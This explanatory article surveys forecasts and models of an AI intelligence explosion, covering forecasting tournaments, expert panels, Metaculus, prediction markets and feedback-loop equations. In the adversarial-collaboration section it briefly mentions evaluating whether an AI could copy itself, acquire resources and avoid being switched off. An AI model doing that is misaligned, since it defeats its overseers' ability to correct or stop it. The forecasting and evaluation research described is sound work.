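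The median forecasts for the period to 2100 were as follows. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The expert forecasts for each named cause come from specialists in that subject.

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
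|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI, at least in percentage points. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into a shared estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts that this did not happen in most categories, and *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports "minimal convergence" over the whole tournament. Participants spent four months reading each other's arguments, so unfamiliarity with those arguments probably doesn't fully explain the remaining disagreement.

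None of these figures is a probability of an intelligence explosion. The tournament matters here mainly because it tested whether argument and track records can settle a dispute about an unprecedented event.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

The answers to distant questions, some about 2100, would not be known in time to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own beliefs and also predicted the median answers of the experts and the superforecasters, and the organisers scored the predictions of the medians. The method assumes that the best way to predict what a careful group will conclude is usually to work out what the evidence supports. When Ezra Karger and three co-authors tested it in 2021 on questions with checkable answers, it produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

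Reciprocal scoring cannot detect an error that everyone shares. It also discourages people from using private knowledge. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased system speed up research and gives an explosion a 30 per cent chance, but expects the other group to say 5 per cent. The engineer scores best by predicting 5 per cent. This is a serious drawback when forecasting an intelligence explosion, because AI companies hold much of the best evidence.

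Delphi deals with the pressure to agree with senior or confident colleagues. Because answers are anonymous, experts can change position between rounds without embarrassment. But agreement at the end does not show that the group is right, since people may move towards the median simply because it is the median. A report that includes the remaining disagreement and the reasons for it is more useful to a planner than one that gives only the final median.

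### What the first results showed

By late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
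| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios between the two columns. But all four resulted from the same advances in language models. If they are counted as a single result, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2 to 1 to 4 to 1.

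The results for climate technology are another reason not to simply trust experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air, experts by more. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, but were more accurate only in the field where progress was in fact faster. Across all the questions that each group answered within its competence, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

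The Institute then compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations that were all close to zero. A planner therefore can't settle the dispute about AI risk by siding with whoever has scored better so far. The test was weak because it used only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions do little to distinguish skilled forecasters from people who rarely predict change.

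For the same reason, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. These results are a good argument for using trends over two or three years, though a trend rule would miss an intelligence explosion.

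The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### Looking for the cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried a smaller and more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the project, which Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

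Participants looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

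Even this crux was hard to define. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether copies of a system would only have to restart one another, or whether the system would have to break into secure private computing clusters. The second is much harder, so the same laboratory result could count as a yes or a no depending on the definition.

The two groups understood each other's arguments fairly well. Their disagreement came mostly from different expectations for the years after 2030 and different views of how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs. Expectations for the years before 2030 explained little of it. The sceptics also thought that people would have time to respond. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction,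 a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this long-run concern among sceptics. Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed, which also separates a gradual transition from an explosion.

A question makes a good crux only if the two sides expect different answers. Marta and Jonas agree about when AI research will be automated, so the date of automation would make a poor crux. A better question is whether, once AI does all the research, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Marta thinks this is 60 per cent likely and Jonas 12 per cent, and observers could start checking within a year or two after automation.

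### Forecasts of a threefold speed-up

METR (2025) worked with the Institute on a pilot study of this kind of early indicator. METR asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about growth in "effective compute", which combines additional computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one and its algorithms need half as much to do the same job, effective compute has risen fourfold.

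Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. If effective compute had grown tenfold in each of those six years, it would have risen a millionfold, and matching that in two years would require average growth of a thousandfold a year.

| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
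|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption about month-long projects removed most of the disagreement, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts' median hardly changed. They moved much further, to above 50 per cent, on the assumption that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

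Experts and superforecasters agreed on the speed-up but not on its effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Superforecasters pointed to physical limits and expected people to intervene.

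With only 18 participants, two or three different answers could change these medians, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The question also sets a lower bar than an intelligence explosion, because a single threefold jump followed by steady progress would count. Its great advantage is that the forecasts should soon be checkable, since the last period that could qualify covers 2027 and 2028. Checking them will depend on whether experts can agree on how to compare models of very different ability. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace uses a different measure and does not show that the world is two-thirds of the way to a threefold jump.

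### The expert panel

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for three years to see whether they change their minds, which one-off studies cannot show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first waves, which included 339 experts. The experts disagreed widely, but their typical forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads.

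In an April and May 2026 survey wave, panellists made forecasts about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

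The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Combining it with their median probability that AGI does arrive this century gives only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Experts also put three-quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, which gives about a 60 per cent chance by then, so the chance reaches 50 per cent between those dates.

Nine months of news changed opinions more noticeably than debate in the 2022 tournament had. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 matches electricity, 9 agriculture and 10 the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Experts gave level 10 an 11 per cent chance. An intelligence explosion would probably be a 10, but AI could also reach that level through decades of steady progress.

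Superforecasters were no longer always more cautious than the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Both groups expected the best system at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of about three and a half hours at that reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

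The panel has come closest to forecasting the feedback loop in its survey wave of November and December 2025, which the Forecasting Research Institute designed around the idea that AI-driven research could cause an explosion of capabilities. The experts predicted that the world's largest data centres would have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by 2030, up from 36 in 2024. They gave an even chance that, by the end of 2032, three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. These forecasts help in judging how much computing power and automation to expect, but data centres could grow as predicted whether AI research sped up, held steady or slowed.

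The same wave produced the coding forecast that GPT-5.2 quickly overtook. A reader's comment on the Institute's post makes that miss look smaller. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems, and no earlier model had solved more than one. But the earlier models had solved different problems, so the number that at least one AI system had solved rose only from three to five.

### What "rapid progress" means

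Many of the panel's forecasts depend on three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The moderate scenario lies between them. An intelligence explosion could produce the rapid scenario but is not required for it.

The Institute at first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) pointed out that the question had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone certain that progress would be moderate should therefore still answer 23 for the rapid scenario if they expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose it. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP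 survey*, adds that many respondents had probably misread the question because it was long and complicated. The Institute corrected its wording, but the original answers remain hard to interpret. The critics also thought the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, which left people who expected very little without a suitable answer.

The scenarios are more useful for conditional forecasts. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians.

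| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters thought faster progress would raise the risk fivefold over the longer periods, mainly because it would leave less time to adapt. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of a similar catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent, without assuming rapid progress. The Institute recruited the two groups separately, so the difference between their estimates does not show that experts have become less worried.

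### Economists and growth

A fast takeoff might also show up in economic output. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Karger and colleagues from several American universities, the Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares economists' views with those of other groups. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, the sample consisted of 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

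All four groups gave roughly similar probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress, though superforecasters leaned towards slow progress and the AI specialists gave rapid progress somewhat more weight. They expected slow progress to add almost nothing to growth in the United States, and moderate progress to add 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. They expected a substantial gain under rapid progress, but only the AI specialists' central forecast exceeded 4 per cent a year. Klement suspects that the specialists were talking up their own industry. People within every group also disagreed strongly about what rapid progress would do.

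LEAP's experts gave similarly restrained forecasts over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them in June and July 2026 for *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with about 2 per cent recently. The median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 per cent.

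At 5 per cent a year an economy doubles in about 14 years, and at 10 per cent in a little over seven. Even a slow takeoff, as Paul Christiano defines it, has world output doubling in four years, which requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Most of these forecasters evidently do not expect human-level AI to bring explosive economic growth. They may be right that factories, laws and habits will slow AI's effect on the economy, and they may also have stayed close to past growth rates because no modern economy has grown explosively. Either way, their forecasts cover economic growth, not the pace of progress inside AI laboratories.

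### Metaculus and the gap after human-level AI

The forecasting site Metaculus lets anyone update a forecast at any time and scores it with points once the answer is known. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed median dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

To count as weakly general, a system must answer questions that depend on what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, score well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and pass a type of Turing test, in which judges cannot reliably tell it from a person. The later milestone requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert judges, do well on tests of broad knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car using a robot.

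The four-year gap between the medians is not a forecast of takeoff speed, because part of it reflects the robotics requirement and neither milestone requires AI to do AI research. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence, but that period may begin before the intelligence explosion does. If a system met the weak standard in 2028, AI took over all AI research in 2033, and superintelligence followed six months later, the answer would be more than five years, even though the explosion took only six months.

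Metaculus's reliability on AI is also uncertain. In its review of 152 resolved AI questions, cited in an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, the forecasts were clearly better than chance but less accurate than the site's average for all subjects. No question about the gap to superintelligence has resolved, so this record is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of that gap.

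### Why markets misprice distant and final events

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, one dollar if an event happens. If a contract costs 20 cents, traders often read this as a 20 per cent chance. That reading fails when the payout is far away. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a dollar in fifty years is worth about 14 cents today, so even a trader who was certain of the event would pay no more than that. Contracts on unlikely events can also stay overpriced. Suppose a contract on an impossible event costs 20 cents and settles in ten years. A sceptic who bets against it ties up 80 cents to receive a dollar, while a bond at 4 per cent would turn the same 80 cents into $1.18. Some exchanges reduce the distortion by paying interest on deposits, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that gamblers don't want to wait fifty years to be paid.

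Interest payments would not help markets forecast human extinction. Someone who bet on extinction could never collect, so a self-interested trader would pay nothing for the contract whether the risk was 1 per cent or 50 per cent. A government therefore could not judge the risk from a low price.

An explosion that made everyone rich would also distort the price, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if such an explosion happens, and traders give it a 10 per cent chance and expect a dollar to be worth only a fifth as much to them afterwards. Leaving interest aside, the fair price is the expected value of the payout to them divided by the average value of a dollar across both outcomes, (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1), or about 2 cents. The price would imply a 2 per cent chance even though every trader believed the chance was 10 per cent.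 Points on Metaculus avoid the problem of interest, but nobody would award them after an extinction either.

Markets are also poorly suited to the conditional questions that matter most to policy, such as whether a pause in AI development would make an explosion less likely. If the pause never happens, the market refunds every bet. If it does happen, the reason may be that AI has already become alarming, and pauses would then be associated with a higher risk of an explosion even if they reduced it.

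Specialised AI forecasters avoid some of these practical difficulties because they need no payment and can answer thousands of conditional questions cheaply. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2026 they equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Institute had found them significantly worse on conditional ones. It is now testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

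Both the best human forecasters and the AI forecasters have been too cautious about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, a forecast that Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures. Some specialists see a run of related misses that could reverse with better luck. Others suspect that starting from historical frequencies, the method that makes superforecasters successful elsewhere, works badly for AI. If the second group is right, the low probabilities that superforecasters gave in 2022 deserve less weight, though the highest estimates would not necessarily be correct.

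## What mathematical models of the feedback loop show

Because there are no past intelligence explosions to count, some economists and forecasters model the AI research loop from its parts. They estimate how much a given amount of research improves AI and how much more research the improved AI can do, then calculate what happens as the loop repeats. The mathematics is fairly simple, but the results depend on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

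### The simplest model

Let A be the capability of AI systems on some agreed scale. In the simplest model, the speed at which A grows depends only on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r, the returns to research, determines how the pace changes as AI improves. Each time A doubles, it grows 2^r times as fast as before. Each doubling also requires twice as large an increase in A as the one before, so it takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long.

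Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Twenty doublings (about 1 million-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 6 years 9 months | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3 years 10 months | 5 years 10 months | 7 years 3 months |

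With r = 1.2, successive doublings take 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 months and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 12 ÷ (1 − 2^(−0.2)), or about 93 months, at which point capability in the model becomes infinite (a vertical asymptote, or singularity). Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Most expect some limit that the equation leaves out to take effect first, though AI might have improved enormously by then.

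With r = 0.8, capability keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In the first section's examples, the loop whose doublings shortened by 30 per cent has an r of about 1.5, and the loop whose doublings lengthened by 20 per cent has an r of about 0.74.

The threshold at r = 1, which gets most of the attention, matters less over a limited range. A thousandfold rise takes 103 months if r is 1.05 and 141 months if r is 0.95. A government preparing for that rise would need to know the starting pace at least as much as whether r is above 1.

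### Where the exponent comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for how research produces new technology, which several later authors have applied to AI:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive that labour is. The other two parameters each describe a way research gets harder.

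- **λ (lambda)** describes crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they duplicate one another's work or spend time coordinating.
- **β (beta)** describes how quickly ideas run out. The higher it is, the more effort each further percentage gain requires, because researchers have already found the easier improvements.

While humans do the research, better software does not create more researchers. A fixed staff would therefore make slower and slower percentage gains, and steady growth requires a growing workforce. Full automation changes this, because AI software that becomes twice as efficient can do twice as much research on the same chips. If C is the computing power available for research, then L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

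dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the same form as the simplest model, with r = 1 + λ − β. The loop therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

For example, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When efficiency doubles, the doubled workforce multiplies the percentage growth rate by 1.62, and the scarcity of ideas multiplies it by 0.71. Growth is then 1.15 times as fast, so r is 1.2. If β is 0.9 instead, the second factor falls to 0.54, growth slows, and r is 0.8.

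Ord points out that this describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use the labour to make AI more intelligent. That is reasonable as long as labour is what limits research, but if chips or data limit it, the lower bound could be too high.

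### Estimates from other software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's equation to data from several fields. They report the ratio λ/β, which crosses 1 at the same point as r but otherwise differs from it. For the chess program Stockfish, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives a ratio of 0.83 and an r of 0.92.

| Field | Progress | Research effort | Central estimate of λ/β | Uncertainty |
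|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1948–2014 | Annual productivity figures | Estimated number of researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming that research effort helps |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Efficiency at a given playing strength | Tests run each day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | Doubled every 6.3 years | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 90% range 0.25–3.10 |
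| Computer vision | Doubled every 9 months | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 90% range 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | Doubled every 11 months | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 90% range 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test logical formulas | Doubled every 2 years | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 90% range 1.28–6.90 |

The last four estimates are above 1, which seems to favour an explosion, but each uses only one figure for progress over the whole period. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues took a study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. They also had to assume a likely range for λ/β before looking at any data, and their assumption gave it an even chance of exceeding 1.

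Stockfish has much better records, with about 255 measurements of its strength. Its central estimate is below 1, but only by slightly more than one standard error. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and its testing by 23 per cent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full statistical model, but this shortcut works only when both have been growing steadily for a long time.

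Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, even though the American figures look precise. Researcher numbers and productivity had risen so closely together that 66 years of data were equivalent to only about three independent observations for separating λ from β.

These figures are also hard to apply to AI because developers' computing power for experiments has grown along with their research staff. If the extra experiments caused some of the progress, an analysis that counts only people will credit researchers with too much of it and make the loop look stronger than it is.

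Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from evidence of this kind that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then also modelled the initial jump in speed when AI takes over research and the distance between today's software and the best possible software. Both can matter as much as r. If automation cut the first doubling in the table from 12 months to four, ten doublings would take less than two years with r = 1.2. If software could improve only a thousandfold, the explosion would end after about ten doublings.

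These studies are not independent of one another. According to Davidson and Houlden, both relied heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and others, apparently the ones in the table above. If those estimates are too high, all three analyses are probably too favourable to an explosion.

### Can more AI researchers help without more chips?

The formula L = C × A measures only labour, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. By one estimate, OpenAI used only a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models and most of the rest for experiments. If the supply of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

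Suppose an improvement takes 10 weeks of thinking and programming and then 10 weeks of experiments. AI that did the first part a hundred times as fast would cut the total from 20 weeks to 10.1, making progress slightly less than twice as fast. Further gains in the AI's ability to think and program would add almost nothing.

The outcome depends heavily on whether labour can replace experiments. Better researchers might get the same information from fewer tests, or work on problems that need less computing. The example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 gives very different results under three assumptions about a doubling of software efficiency.

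| What happens when software efficiency doubles | r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort doubles, because only labour matters or because experiments also become twice as cheap | 1.2 | Speeds up |
| Labour doubles but experiments do not, and both matter equally | 0.85 | Slows down |
| Research effort stays the same, because the number of experiments limits it completely | 0.5 | Slows down sharply |

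In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute one for the other. If a company buys much more computing and hires far fewer people when chips become cheaper, the two are good substitutes. If it keeps them in nearly the same proportion, it probably needs both.

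Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the results as inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors, so they are partly criticizing their own work. Besides the quality of the data, a major difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with final training runs. A company can test many ideas cheaply if small models reliably show what will happen in large ones. Otherwise, the cost of useful experiments rises with the size of the best models.

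Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient as well. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore run more experiments each year, as in the first row of the table. Their reply is strong if researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed size, but weaker if they must always experiment with models close to the largest available, because the larger experiments would use up the compute saved.

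Evidence on where efficiency has improved also weakens the reply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the main stage of training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. The compute needed for small experiments has therefore fallen much more slowly than the headline figures suggest.

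Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. This would test the objection directly, but it would be expensive. Using AI labour in place of human labour would cost less. Companies could also run an even cheaper survey, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The managers could only give opinions, but they make this trade-off in their work.

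### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If the loop does overcome these bottlenecks, the simplest model allows only one kind of growth faster than exponential, the kind that reaches infinity at a definite date. In August 2026 Ord showed that this is a result of the particular equation. He considered the alternative

dA/dt = A log A

Here the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date because the doublings don't shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. If A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year, A will have doubled 3 times by the end of the second year, 7 times by the end of the third and 1,023 times by the end of the tenth.

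Ord thinks such an equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they could use one another's discoveries. He admits that a little crowding, or ideas becoming scarcer, could easily upset this balance. If this were his only argument, the result would be mainly of mathematical interest.

Ord's second argument is more important for forecasting. In the equations above, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. In practice, a company has to finish designing, training or modifying a system before that system can help with its successor. He calls the time for one round of improvement the "generation time".

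If every round takes at least a week, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, and because each adds a finite amount, however large, capability cannot become infinite by then. An asymptote therefore requires rounds to shorten toward zero quickly enough that their total length stays finite. Rounds that last 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on all fit within two years, but the total for rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, even though they also shrink toward zero.

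Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described the first pattern in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who ran on the computers they were improving. If they doubled computer speed in two years, they would then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling. The doubling after that would take six months, and if this continued, the speed would become infinite after four years. Chips take time to design and manufacture, so the doubling times would stop getting shorter long before then.

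AI capability could still rise dramatically even if each round of improvement took some minimum time. In the example with r = 1.2, the nineteenth doubling is the first to take less than a month. It begins after about 85 months, when AI is about 260,000 times as capable as at the start. If each round took at least a month and at most doubled capability, growth would from then on settle at one doubling a month.

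Ord thinks a similar course is plausible. Progress would begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened each round, continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and then level off. This gives forecasters a reason to track how long companies take to train each new model, and Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report these times.

Ord also concludes that growth over a limited period can be evidence for or against an explosion but can't confirm it or rule it out without strong assumptions about the equation that governs growth. Suppose that AI capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. The simplest model would imply an approaching asymptote, but if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would never become infinite.

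A measure of intelligence can also become infinite without intelligence itself being infinite. If a system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but a better system might still solve harder problems or use less computation. Ord gives METR's time horizon as a similar measure.

These results make growth to literal infinity less likely, but they give much less reason to expect slow change. AI that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress every year, even if the pace never rose again.

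### How the AI Futures Model works

The simple equations start from the point where AI has taken over all research, while the AI Futures Project tries to model the whole path from today's systems to superintelligence. The December 2025 version of its model used the same formulas throughout, but the forecasters divided the results into three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** The forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizon and guess how long a horizon an automated coder would need. They then adjust the trend because growth in chips, staff and investment may slow, because AI already helps with research, and because longer tasks may become easier to master.
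2. **Automating research taste.** "Research taste" is the ability to choose good directions, select experiments and learn from the results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).
3. **Improving without people.** AI systems now do all the research. The simulation continues until they approach the limits of intelligence, which can include a stage at which AI is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

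The second stage depends on how much faster coding speeds up research when experiments are limited, how good the first automated coder's research taste is, and how quickly that taste improves. In the third stage, further gains in coding speed matter less and less because the company lacks the computing power to run everything its AI systems can write. The fastest takeoffs come from AI systems that choose better experiments.

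The outcome in this model therefore depends on a balance similar to the one between λ and β. If AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. If ideas become scarce faster, the feedback loop fades unless the company adds computing power. Davidson and Houlden instead focused on how quickly software efficiency had improved in the past. Efficiency is easier to measure than taste, but taste may determine progress more directly when experiments are scarce.

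The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". One contested choice is whether to assume that the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially even without AI systems helping with the research. The forecasters argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. Ord's warning about such measures applies here, because an infinite horizon on METR's tasks would not show that a system could run a laboratory.

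The forecasters also adjust the model's results afterwards. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years, but his own forecast was 60 per cent. He raised it mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and because AI companies might shift to research that needs fewer experiments. Both reasons are sensible, but nobody can calculate from them how large the increase should be.

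Changes to the model have affected its forecasts more than new data has. The December version put the central date for automated coding three to five years later than the project's previous model did, mostly because the forecasters had revised how they represented AI's help with research. In 2026 they also added the time that companies need to retrain an AI model before it can benefit from better software, a practical version of Ord's generation time. This addition made very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo considers the project's model the best existing one of the process, but he trusts it less on takeoff speed than on timelines.

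### How strong the loop was in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop from current data. They define an "intelligence explosion" more narrowly than most authors, as capability becoming infinite in finite time. Their calculation concerns "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems keep speeding up progress without any growth in computing power or human labour. This is closer to what most people mean by an intelligence explosion.

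One paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. Its condition is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

- **The return to research** is how much a 1 per cent increase in research effort raises the efficiency of algorithms in the long run. Both had roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues used 1 per cent.
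- **The effect of algorithms on capability** is about 6.5. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the ECI.
- **The effect of capability on research** is how much one extra ECI point raises research productivity. They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

The required gain in research productivity is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

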